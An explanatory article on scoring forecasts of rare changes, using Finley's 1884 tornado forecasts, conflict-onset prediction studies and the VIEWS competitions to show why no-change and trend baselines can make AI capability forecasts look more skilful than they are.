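# Testing whether AI capability forecasts anticipate new abilities or only extend what is already there

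## Why a forecast of no change can score well

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. Researchers judge such forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Because most things don't change from one month to the next, a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right without having foreseen anything. Meteorologists ran into this problem with tornado forecasts in 1884, and several of the scores they devised in response are still in use.

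### Finley's tornado forecasts

John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army's weather service, took charge of an army project on tornadoes in 1882, according to Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*. Between March and May 1884 Finley issued experimental forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he studied the latest weather map and stated, for each district, whether conditions over the next eight hours (sixteen, for some of the May forecasts) were favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reads "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and adds up the three months as follows:

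| | Tornado came | No tornado came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct forecasts of no tornado) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published his accuracy, the percentage of forecasts that came true. Over the whole period it was (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a person who predicted "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 2,752 times. That is an accuracy of 98.2%, higher than Finley's.

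When a forecaster who never predicts tornadoes changes one forecast to a warning, he gains one correct forecast if a tornado comes and loses one if none does. Warnings therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them come true. Of Finley's 100 warnings, 28 came true and 72 did not, so he made 2,708 correct forecasts, 44 fewer than the 2,752 he would have made by never warning. In the monthly figures that Murphy reprints, more than half of his warnings came true only once, in the eight-hour forecasts for May. Tornadoes followed 8 of those 10 warnings, and his accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.5% for never warning. In March, 6 of his 43 warnings came true, and his accuracy was well below what he would have had by never warning.

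Gilbert traced the mistake to the assumption that forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado are equally difficult. The difference in difficulty depends on the base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens. Here it was 51 / 2,803, or 1.8%, so Finley's 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado account for almost all of his accuracy score, and how well he forecast tornadoes barely affects it.

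Two other ratios from the same table leave those quiet periods out:

- Hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 28 / 51 = 55%. This is the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted.
- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 28 / 100 = 28%. This is the share of predicted tornadoes that came.

Finley's precision of 28%, though low, was far better than chance. If he had issued his 100 warnings at random, only about two (1.8%) would have come true. When he forecast no tornado, one occurred on only 23 of 2,703 occasions, or 0.9%. A tornado was thus more than thirty times as likely when he forecast one as when he did not, so he clearly had some ability to tell dangerous conditions from safe ones. Someone who never forecasts a tornado makes no such distinction and has a hit rate of zero.

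Neither the hit rate nor precision is a reliable measure by itself. A forecaster who warned of a tornado in every district, every time, would have a hit rate of 100% and a precision of 1.8%. One who warned only on the two or three most threatening days of the year might have excellent precision but miss nearly every tornado. The World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research therefore recommends reading the hit rate together with the share of warnings that were false. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the stakes. Murphy cites an 1890 paper by Nichols, who argued that a probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might not justify an ordinary weather prediction.

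### Persistence, trends and onsets

"Never a tornado" is close to what meteorologists call a persistence forecast, or no-change forecast, which predicts that the present state will continue. If it is dry now, the forecast is dry weather, and if a test score is 40%, the forecast is 40%. A trend extrapolation predicts that a score will keep changing at its past rate or along the curve that best fits its past values. If the score rose from 30% to 40% last year, a straight-line extrapolation gives 50% for next year. Anyone with the past record can make either forecast in a minute without knowing why the numbers change, so both are useful baselines that a forecaster who claims insight ought to beat.

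A persistence forecast does best where conditions last. Tornadoes are over in minutes, but a country at war this month will probably be at war next month, and an AI system that can solve a type of problem today will normally still solve it next year. Such fields require a distinction between continuation and onset, the first appearance of something that was absent. Violence in a previously peaceful country is an onset, and so is the first time a model's score passes a threshold set in advance. The at-risk set contains the cases in which the onset has not happened by the forecast date but still could. It excludes countries already at war and tests on which models have already passed the threshold. A persistence forecast gets nearly all of the excluded cases right, but it misses every onset in the at-risk set.

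In the debate over Finley's figures, H. H. Clayton pointed out in 1891 that the percentage of successful forecasts is bound to be higher in settled weather than in changeable weather. A year later, H. A. Hazen did not want to count forecasts of near certainties at all. Murphy also quotes Hazen's view that, over time, the most successful forecaster will be the one best at predicting changes.

### Scoring probabilities

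Finley had to say yes or no. Most forecasters of AI and of conflict now give probabilities, and the usual score for these is the one that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Write p for the stated probability of the event, and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened and o = 0 if it did not. In the form now common for yes/no events:

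Brier score = the average of (p − o)² over all forecasts

Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance on Monday, and it rains, and a 10% chance on Tuesday, and it stays dry. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and the Brier score is their average, 0.025. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, a reference point that *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system that predicts events, also gives. (Brier's own version added in the squared error for "no rain" as well, so his figures are twice as large.)

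The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can expect to do best only by stating the probabilities they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability of an event is q but announces p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where lower is better. The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. Brier intended this, and complained that under older systems forecasters tended to play the scoring system instead of forecasting the weather.

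Being proper does not protect the score from the base rate. A person who announces the base rate b on every occasion gets a Brier score of b(1 − b). For an event that happens half the time this is 0.25, but for Finley's tornadoes it is 0.018, which looks superb and required no knowledge of any particular day. A low Brier score on rare events therefore says very little until one sets it beside the score of a baseline. The skill score does this. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total gain that was possible. Since a perfect Brier score is 0, the formula becomes:

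Skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of the baseline)

A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative score is worse. Brier's paper gives an example of ten real rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. On today's scale the forecasts scored about 0.095, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. The skill score is 1 − 0.095 / 0.21, or about 0.55, so the forecasts achieved a little over half of the possible improvement.

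A skill score depends on the baseline used to calculate it. For yes/no forecasts, the Brier score is the share of forecasts that were wrong, and Finley was wrong 95 times. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been wrong 51 times, so Finley's skill score against that baseline is 1 − 95 / 51, or −0.86. Against random warnings issued as often as his, it is +0.36, the figure in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre. Both scores are correct, but Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, take the demanding view that skill means improvement over the best naive prediction available, which in Finley's case is clearly not random warning.

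The yes/no format was part of the problem. If Finley had said "28%" wherever he forecast a tornado and "0.9%" everywhere else, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, against 0.0179 for always stating the base rate, and his skill score would have been +0.14. This somewhat overstates his skill, because he could have known those two percentages only afterwards. Still, it suggests that his forecasts contained useful information that the yes/no format and the accuracy measure hid.

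### Ranking cases, and the danger of pooling them

Work on rare events also commonly uses the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a forecast ranks cases. Given one random case in which the event happened and one in which it did not, the AUC is the chance that the forecast gave the first a higher probability, with ties counting as half. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains it the same way for medical tests, as the chance that a random patient with a disease gets a higher reading than a random healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

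The person who never forecasts a tornado treats all cases alike, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. Finley's AUC is 0.76, so the measure puts the two in the right order. But AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the cases. A forecaster could halve every probability and keep the same AUC, so a good value is no evidence that the stated probabilities are about right.

A worse difficulty affects both the AUC and the skill score. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands, one warm and one cold, where forecasters can know each island's climate but can't predict its weather. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. The forecasts have no skill on either island taken alone. But when Hamill and Juras pooled simulated forecasts from both islands, the usual scores indicated skill, and the apparent skill grew as the two climates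 were set further apart.

A simplified case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the event happens on 90% of days on the warm island and 10% of days on the cold one, and the forecaster gives those two probabilities every day. The Brier score is 0.09. With both islands combined, the base rate is 50%, which gives a baseline score of 0.25, a skill score of 0.64 and an AUC of 0.90. All of this apparent skill comes from knowing which island is which. Within each island the forecast never changes, so the skill score is 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

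Hamill and Juras recommend calculating scores separately for groups of cases with similar base rates, then averaging them if a single figure is needed. They also advise first checking that a forecast known to have no skill scores zero. Their island example applies to conflict forecasting, with countries at war in place of the warm island and countries at peace in place of the cold one.

### Benchmarks and capability forecasts

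An AI benchmark is a set of tasks, such as mathematics questions or programming problems, and a model's benchmark score is usually the share it gets right. A capability forecast predicts such a score, or the date on which some model will reach a chosen level. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the usual method as selecting an indicator, estimating how fast it is changing, and solving for the date. The scores of these forecasts can be inflated in the same way as with the islands. Suppose that AI models pass 40 of 100 tests today and, a year from now, pass those 40 and four more. A persistence forecast, which says that the same 40 will be passed and the other 60 failed, is right about 96 of the 100 tests and has an AUC of 0.95. The at-risk set is the 60 tests that no model passes today, and it contains four onsets. The persistence forecast predicts none of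 them, so within this set its hit rate is zero and its AUC is 0.5. Finley's problem also recurs, because the forecast's accuracy within the at-risk set is still 93%.

No-change forecasts of AI scores can also be hard to improve on because recent scores carry a lot of information. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open-source language models on 12 sets of dated material, from news questions to patents. The models stayed fixed while the material grew newer. Predicting that each year's score would match the previous year's gave an average error about a third lower than predicting the mean of all earlier scores. With monthly scores, the error was about a fifth lower, and every method that modelled how scores changed over time did better than the no-change forecast.

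That last result matters for forecasts of AI progress, because models keep improving and scores tend to rise. A forecaster can therefore beat a persistence forecast just by extending the past trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that the best models were gaining 0.55 units a year on its scale of general capability, extends that trend to October 2028, and calls the result a naive forecast. Such a forecast may turn out to be accurate and useful, but its success would show only that the trend continued. To support a claim of having foreseen a new ability, a forecaster has to beat both the persistence forecast and the trend extrapolation on cases where the ability was still absent.

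## Predicting war in countries long at peace

Someone who knows only which countries have fought recently can score well at forecasting conflict without predicting any new wars. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) measured how much of a forecast's score comes from that knowledge, and tested whether newspaper reports can help predict violence where there has been none for years.

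### The conflict trap

Mueller and Rauh used the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths in armed conflict around the world, to total the deaths in each month for about 190 countries. They count an onset when a country goes from a month without conflict deaths to a month with at least one. They exclude the later months of continuing violence, so predicting that a war will go on does not improve a model's score. This leaves an at-risk set of about 56,000 country-months (one country in one month) with 2,112 onsets, a base rate of 3.8%.

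A threshold of one death is low enough to put an isolated terrorist attack in the same class as the first battle of a civil war. But Mueller and Rauh report similar results when they require 50 deaths in a month.

Almost 90% of onsets come within two years of earlier violence. Just after violence stops, the risk that it will start again the next month is close to 40%. The risk then falls steadily. Beyond two years the monthly risk is about 0.5%, and beyond ten years it is about 0.2%. Researchers call this pattern the conflict trap, because countries get stuck in cycles of repeated violence.

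Because of the conflict trap, a country's recent past predicts violence extremely well, but policymakers hardly need a model to know that a country just out of a war is in danger. Mueller and Rauh therefore concentrate on what they call the hard problem, predicting violence in countries without a recent history of it. Their hard cases are country-months with no conflict death in the previous ten years. Warnings in these cases would also be especially valuable, since a first outbreak can pull a stable country into the trap.

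### Three models and two sets of scores

Mueller and Rauh compared three models. The history model uses the number of months since the last conflict death, since the last month with at least 50 deaths, and since the last month with at least 500.

The text model uses more than four million articles, most of them from BBC Monitor, which translates news from over 150 countries. A topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, reduces the articles to 30 topics. The researchers then gave the topics names such as "terror" and "trade". The text model's inputs are the share of each topic in a country's news that month, a running total that gives older months less weight, and the amount of text. The combined model uses both history and text.

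All three are random forests, which average the results of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts past country-months into groups by a series of conditions, such as whether the last death was more than a year ago. The tree's risk estimate for a new case is the share of onsets in the group that case falls into.

Mueller and Rauh backtested the models, forecasting each month using only data from before it. They trained the models on data up to January 2005, forecast February 2005, added that month's news and deaths, retrained, and repeated the process up to August 2020. They then calculated the AUC for all cases and for the hard cases alone. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

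| Model | AUC, all cases | AUC, hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.53 (0.44–0.63) |
| Text | 0.84 (0.83–0.85) | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) |
| History and text | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.86) |

The history model's predictions have an excellent score overall but are no better than guessing on the hard cases.

To see how this happens, take round numbers that roughly fit the data. Suppose 90% of onsets, but only 20% of quiet months, occur in countries with violence in the past two years. Now consider a crude rule that gives all those countries one high risk and all other countries one low risk. The AUC compares pairs, each made up of one onset and one quiet month:

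- In 72% of pairs (0.9 × 0.8), the onset is in a recently violent country and the quiet month is in a peaceful one. The rule ranks these correctly.
- In 18% of pairs both countries are recently violent, and in 8% both are peaceful. These are ties and count half, which adds 13 points.
- In the remaining 2%, the onset is in the peaceful country, and the rule gets the order wrong.

The crude rule's AUC is 0.72 + 0.13, or 0.85. The history model does better because it also separates a country one month after a war from a country twenty months after one. Among the peaceful countries, the crude rule ties every pair, so its AUC is 0.5. Those pairs are only 8% of the total, so ranking them perfectly would have raised the overall AUC by only 0.04.

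For the same reason, the overall AUC doesn't show the value of the newspapers. Adding four million articles to the history model leaves that figure at 0.92, but on the hard cases the articles account for all of the combined model's skill. The text model already outperforms the history model on onsets more than 30 months after earlier violence, well before the ten-year mark.

Mueller and Rauh chose the hard cases with a ten-year rule that uses only information available on the date of the forecast and applies equally to countries that then stayed quiet. If they had chosen the wars that came as a surprise, they would have selected for failed forecasts and had no quiet months in which to count false alarms. A government also could not have known in advance which countries belonged to the group.

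Unsurprisingly, the terror topic takes up almost twice as much of a country's news coverage before a hard onset as in other months. The forecasts also draw on the decline in stories about the economy and trade before violence. Adding standard political and social indicators, or the prices of 60 commodities, did not consistently improve on forecasts from history and text.

### How many warnings come true

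An AUC of 0.79 is well above chance, but most warnings would still be false. Suppose a forecaster catches half of all hard onsets and raises false alarms in 10% of quiet months. At a base rate of 0.2%, 100,000 country-months contain 200 onsets and 99,800 quiet months. The forecaster would catch 100 onsets and raise 9,980 false alarms, so about 1% of the warnings would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%.

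A longer forecast window raises precision but makes the warning less specific about when war would start. A monthly risk of 0.2% adds up to about 2.4% over a year, and at that base rate the same hit rate and false-alarm rate give a precision of about 11%.

Whether such warnings are worth acting on depends on the costs of false alarms and missed conflicts. Mueller and Rauh assume, for illustration, that an outbreak of conflict does $100 billion of damage, that a month of preventive action costs $1 billion, and that the action works one time in four. If the probability of an outbreak is q, acting saves 0.25 × q × $100 billion on average, or 25q billion dollars, which exceeds the $1 billion cost when q is above 4%. If prevention works only one time in twenty, the break-even point rises to 20%.

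The cutoffs that minimised total costs in the backtest were close to these values, at 4.7% and about 20%. With the lower cutoff, a policymaker would have intervened in about 25 countries a month. Only 16% of the interventions in the paper's example came before an onset, but they still saved money overall because a miss costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm. The estimated savings over the whole period were $13 trillion with the more effective prevention and $1 trillion with the less effective kind. The peer-reviewed version of *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, published in 2022, has the same estimates.

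The dollar amounts depend on assumed costs and success rates, so they are best read as an example of the method. The calculation also assumes that publishing a forecast does not change anyone's behaviour. Most of the interventions would go to countries that have just come out of a conflict. A country ten years at peace has an estimated risk of about 0.2%, which would have to rise more than twentyfold to cross even the lower cutoff.

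The model made different kinds of errors in different countries. In Lesotho, the estimated risk rose during the political crisis of 2014, when shots were fired in an alleged coup attempt, but the Uppsala data record no onset that year. In Belarus, the model missed the onset of August 2020. Tunisia and Cameroon were above the cutoff for a long time before violence began. A monthly score counts those early warnings as false alarms, although they might have been useful to a government with a slow-acting prevention programme.

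### Predicting places and predicting times

The island problem may also affect the hard-case AUC, because some countries that have been at peace for ten years are permanently more fragile than others. Mueller and Rauh find that many of the changes in news coverage before onsets remain when they allow for fixed differences between countries, which suggests that the news carries some information about timing. But the AUC of 0.79 doesn't show how much of the skill comes from timing.

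Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, separated the two much more directly. They predicted local violence one year ahead in Indonesian subdistricts (2008–2014) and Colombian municipalities (1998–2005), where the records are unusually good. Their models used more than 350 variables in each country, including terrain, religion, crop prices, rainfall and detailed histories of violence.

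The models were very good at predicting which places would have at least five violent incidents in the coming year, with an AUC of 0.94 in Indonesia and 0.92 in Colombia. Local violence has no obvious equivalent of the outbreak of a civil war, so Blattman and colleagues also predicted escalations, which they defined as unusually large increases over the previous year (about five more incidents in Indonesia and three or four more in Colombia). The AUCs for escalations also look respectable, at 0.84 in Indonesia and 0.80 in Colombia.

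Most of that apparent skill comes from identifying places where violence tends to rise sharply from time to time, not from predicting when it will rise. When Blattman and colleagues used only characteristics that stayed fixed in their data, such as terrain, the AUC for escalations was still 0.84 in Indonesia and 0.77 in Colombia. Fixed characteristics cannot explain why violence rises in one year and not in the next.

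In a stricter test, the researchers tried to predict only each place's deviations from its past average. The models explained about 1% of the variation in Indonesia. In Colombia, the models' errors were larger than the variation, so they had no predictive skill.

These results also have Finley's problem. With the cutoff chosen for the highest accuracy, the combined Indonesian model correctly predicted whether there would be an escalation in 96.4% of cases, but it predicted fewer than 5% of the escalations that happened. Escalations happened in only 3.3% of cases, so never predicting one would have been right 96.7% of the time.

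Blattman and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The timing of violence may be largely a matter of chance, or their records may be too short. Strategy may also matter, since governments send troops where they expect trouble and attackers may strike where nobody expects them. Their results don't contradict those of Mueller and Rauh, who studied whole countries using monthly news. Blattman and colleagues had mostly annual data and no news text. Their results do show that even a decent AUC on changes can come from differences between places, and that a test of foresight has to compare each place with its own past.

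### Forecasts made in real time

Mueller and Rauh have published monthly forecasts on a public website, ConflictForecast, since July 2021. *Introducing a Global Dataset on Conflict Forecasts and News Topics* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the system on data from 2010 onwards. The paper changes two definitions from the earlier work. A hard onset must now follow more than five years of peace, and "armed conflict" now requires at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. The system does not try to predict invasions by another state.

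For armed conflict within the next twelve months, the model with both history and text has an AUC of about 0.92 on all onsets and 0.85 on hard ones. Precision falls much more than AUC. When the cutoff is set to catch half of all onsets, more than 80% of warnings are right. On hard onsets, a cutoff that catches only 20% of them gives a precision of about 20%, so four in five warnings are false. This is still several times better than chance, because the base rate is only a few per cent. Mueller and colleagues recommend that users who want to spot rare surprises also look at the text-only model, which is more sensitive to the news and does slightly better on hard onsets when the cutoff allows very few warnings.

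The evidence that hard onsets can be predicted from the news comes mainly from backtests, with few forecasts made before the events. The twelve-month evaluation runs from January 2010 to August 2022, and the website was live for only the last 14 of those 152 months. The researchers also chose some of the model's settings using data from the early 2010s, a period included in the evaluation. For a finer map of about 65,000 squares, each 55 kilometres across, they report an AUC of 0.97 from live forecasts alone. But that result covers only three months of forecasts, and it has the same defect as the history model's 0.92 because it mixes squares with recent violence and quiet ones.

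### A model that cannot predict onsets in quiet areas

Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, presents ShapeFinder, a model that can compete with the best forecasting systems even though it does not address the hard problem of predicting war after a long peace. It compares the pattern of deaths in an area over the past year with similar patterns since 1989 and bases its forecast on what followed them. For any area with no deaths in the previous twelve months, it always predicts zero.

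To check how much such a model must miss, Schincariol drew the zones month by month over about ten years of past data. On average, roughly 10% of the deaths in the following six months fell outside the zones, as did about 25% of the map squares with any deaths. Most of these misses were onsets, including the start of the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in late 2020.

In tests on 2022 and 2023, ShapeFinder nevertheless had lower errors than the forecasts of VIEWS, a leading conflict-forecasting project. Even outside the active zones, where ShapeFinder always predicted zero, it did at least as well as VIEWS. Much of this is due to the usual error score. If a forecaster predicts 100 deaths in one square and they occur in the next, the score penalises both the false alarm and the miss, while a forecaster who predicted nothing is penalised only for the miss. When events are this rare and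 this hard to locate, predicting zero is the safest way to score well. Schincariol therefore suggests judging models by their error in active zones and, in quiet ones, by a separate measure that gives a large reward for predicting an onset.

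## Scoring forecasts of change in violence

VIEWS, the project whose forecasts Schincariol used for comparison, had run into this problem in a competition it opened in 2020. The organisers asked for forecasts of changes in violence and designed a new score for them. At the country level, no entry beat a forecast of no change on that score, partly because the level of violence stays the same in most months and partly because of how the score works.

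### The first VIEWS competition

Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi (2022) explain in *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* why they asked for forecasts of changes in violence. Most earlier systems predicted whether a place would have violence at all. They did this well because conflict tends to recur, but they failed to predict sharp rises and falls in deaths, which policymakers particularly want to know about.

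The competition covered Africa and counted deaths in conflicts involving at least one government. Fifteen teams sent in 17 sets of forecasts, nine for whole countries and eight for squares about 55 kilometres across. For each country or square they had to predict this quantity:

Change = ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in the last known month + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns equal ratios into equal differences. A rise from 100 deaths to 270 therefore counts about as much as a rise from 1,000 to 2,700. Zero has no logarithm, so the organisers added one to every count. One drawback is that the target does not distinguish onsets from escalations. A rise from no deaths to 10 and a rise from 10 to 120 both give a change of 2.4.

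The teams had data up to August 2020 and forecast each month from October 2020 to March 2021, two to seven months ahead. Six months contain few large changes, so they also backtested their models on the 36 months from January 2017 to December 2019.

The organisers supplied two baselines. One was a set of random forests, which used more than 400 variables at the country level, and the other predicted zero change everywhere. Vestby and colleagues, a competing team, had suggested the zero forecast. It had a lower squared error than any of their own models, including the one that best predicted changes where they happened.

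Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi judged that models built mainly on past violence did well in continuing conflicts but were poorly suited to predicting outbreaks in peaceful places. They considered entries that used news reports or Wikipedia page views better suited to predicting these outbreaks, which fits Mueller and Rauh's earlier results on the same problem. Even so, most of the country-level models missed an outbreak in Tanzania in October 2020, when violence spread across the border from Mozambique.

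### A score for the direction of change

The organisers announced mean squared error as the main score. It takes no account of direction. If the true change is −0.2, forecasts of +0.1 and −0.5 are equally wrong, although one predicts an escalation and the other a decline. They therefore added TADDA, short for "targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation". Lower is better:

TADDA = |forecast − outcome| + direction penalty

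The penalty applies when the forecast and the outcome lie on opposite sides of a tolerance band from −0.048 to +0.048, which covers changes of up to about 5%. The penalty equals the distance from the forecast to the nearer edge of the band. If a team predicts +0.5 and the outcome is −0.5, the error is 1 and the penalty is 0.452, for a total of 1.452. A forecast of no change would have scored 0.5, and it can never incur the penalty because zero lies inside the band.

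Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, investigated why no change did so well. They compared it with the VIEWS ensemble, a weighted average of the competing teams' forecasts, and with a simple forecast of their own. The figures are for countries in 2017–2019, averaged over all six distances ahead:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | TADDA |
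|---|---|---|
| VIEWS ensemble | 0.559 | 0.385 |
| Simple forecast, reporting the mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple forecast, adjusted for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |

Compared with a forecast of no change, the ensemble has a skill score of +0.30 on squared error and −0.03 on TADDA. The squared-error score is slightly too high, because the organisers set the ensemble's weights using squared errors from the same three years.

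The forecast of no change did well partly because the true change was zero in 72% of cases. The rest of the explanation is what each score encourages a forecaster to report.

### Why TADDA favours small predictions

A forecaster who is unsure of the outcome but must give a single number should choose the one with the best expected score. For squared error, that is the mean of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For absolute error, it is the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. If the probability of no change is more than half, the median is zero, however large the possible escalation. Under absolute error, as under accuracy in Finley's case, a warning therefore improves the expected score only if it will probably come true.

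TADDA's direction penalty can raise the bar further. Consider a forecaster who has predicted a rise of 5%, at the upper edge of the band, and wonders whether to go a little higher. Let u be the probability of a rise of more than 5% and d the probability of a fall of more than 5%. Going higher has three possible effects:

- With probability u, the forecast moves closer to the outcome.
- With probability 1 − u, it moves further away by the same amount.
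- With probability d, the direction penalty also grows by that amount.

The move improves the expected score only if u is greater than (1 − u) + d, which means u must exceed (1 + d) / 2. If the forecaster sees a 60% chance of a rise and a 30% chance of a fall, u must exceed 65%, but it is at most 60%. The best forecast is then a rise of only 5%, even if the forecaster thinks deaths could easily triple.

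Bracher and colleagues illustrate the effect with simulated outcomes. Their forecaster knows the true probabilities, including a 62% chance of a rise of more than 5%. The mean change is 0.167 and the median is 0.120, but the best number to report under TADDA is 0.060. Reporting the mean gives an expected score of 0.219, so even this forecaster can do slightly worse than one who always reports zero (0.216). Many of the competing teams had tuned their models to squared error, which rewards reporting the mean.

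In a country that has long been at peace, deaths cannot fall, so d is zero and the required probability is 50%. With a monthly risk of about 0.2%, the best forecast under TADDA is always no change.

The scoring committee based its accuracy awards on squared error instead of TADDA, stating that no model could beat a forecast of no change on TADDA. The table shows that this claim was too strong. Bracher and colleagues built their simple forecast from the last nine monthly death counts in each country, treating each count as equally likely to recur. The forecast lost narrowly to no change on TADDA when they reported the mean of those possibilities, but won when they reported the best number for TADDA. Almost 79% of the winning version's predictions were zero.

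The simple forecast had a squared error of 0.575, achieving 93% of the ensemble's improvement over a forecast of no change, and it was more accurate than the ensemble at two, three and four months ahead. Monthly death counts fluctuate, and an average of recent months is usually a better guide to the next few than the latest month alone. But after nine months without deaths, the simple forecast always predicts no change, so it cannot predict an onset of violence in a quiet country. Most of the improvement on squared error was therefore possible without predicting such onsets.

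Bracher and colleagues suggest scoring the predicted size of the change by squared or absolute error, and the stated probability of an increase by Brier score. A more general solution is to ask forecasters for a probability for every possible outcome.

### The second competition and whole distributions

VIEWS adopted that solution in its next competition, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024). Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. For each place and month, a team could supply up to 1,000 possible death counts, drawn in proportion to their probability. If 990 of the 1,000 were zero, the forecast gave a 99% chance of no deaths. The live forecasts covered July 2024 to June 2025 and used data up to April 2024. Backtests covered each year from 2018 to 2023.

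The organisers argue that single numbers are least informative where early warning would be most useful, because the best single number for a peaceful place is usually close to zero. A mean can also hide a small chance of many deaths, which only a full distribution would show. For example, an 80% chance of one death and a 20% chance of two has a mean of 1.2 deaths, and so does a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. The organisers also went back from logarithms to plain death counts, because taking logarithms had involved adding one to every count. That choice was arbitrary and had a large effect, since about 87% of the country-months and 99% of the square-months had no deaths.

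The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible number of deaths, the forecast gives a probability that the true count will be no higher than that number. The CRPS is the sum of the squared errors of these probabilities, each calculated as in a Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. For a forecast that gives a single number with certainty, it equals the absolute error.

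A good warning may improve even a proper score only slightly. Suppose a place has a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. A forecaster who states exactly this has an expected CRPS of 1.188. One who says there will certainly be no deaths has an expected CRPS of 1.2, which is only about 1% worse.

The margins in practice were similarly small. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that covered 13,110 squares in Africa and the Middle East. The model first estimates the chance of any deaths in a square, then the likely number if there are some. In every year of the backtests, it had a better CRPS than all five baselines, one of which forecast zero deaths everywhere. The improvement over the zero forecast ranged from about 1% in 2022 to 12% in 2019. In the live forecasts, the team's models ranked first among all entries for squares,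 according to the VIEWS evaluation that the paper reports.

These results show some skill but provide little evidence about whether the forecasts can predict onsets of violence. Across the six years, the average CRPS of almost every forecast rose and fell with the total number of deaths. For the forecast of zero deaths, it was 0.13 in 2020 and 0.94 in 2021, because extremely deadly months in a few places dominated the average. Mittermaier and colleagues also found their model better at identifying where people would die than when. For one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, the model put the chance of deaths below 1% before substantial violence broke out. Some other entries used only each country's past death counts, so they could not predict outbreaks at all, as Hegre and colleagues note of one of them.

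### The forecaster's dilemma

If peaceful months and the largest wars swamp the average, it is tempting to score only the cases in which violence broke out. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that this rewards exaggeration. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger part due to chance. The outcomes had an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1. They then compared three forecasters, first on all outcomes and then on the largest 5%:

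| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Reports the predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who always adds 2.5 is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, of which only about 0.7 was predictable and the rest was luck. An honest forecast therefore falls well short whenever an extreme event occurs, and a forecaster who always exaggerates comes closer.

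Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and see it in public debate. After 2008, economists who had predicted a crash gained a reputation for superior foresight, but few people considered how often they had predicted one before. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

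The effect is even stronger for yes/no events. If a judge looks only at wars that happened, a forecaster who gives every country a 100% chance of war every month gets a perfect Brier score. Giving the wars extra weight without dropping the other cases has a milder form of the same effect. Suppose each onset counts k times as much as each quiet month, and the forecaster believes that the probability of an onset is q. The announcement with the best expected Brier score is then:

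p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

With k = 100, a forecaster who believes that the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by announcing about 50%. To avoid rewarding this exaggeration, any bonus for correctly predicted onsets, such as the one Schincariol suggests for quiet areas, needs a matching penalty for false alarms.

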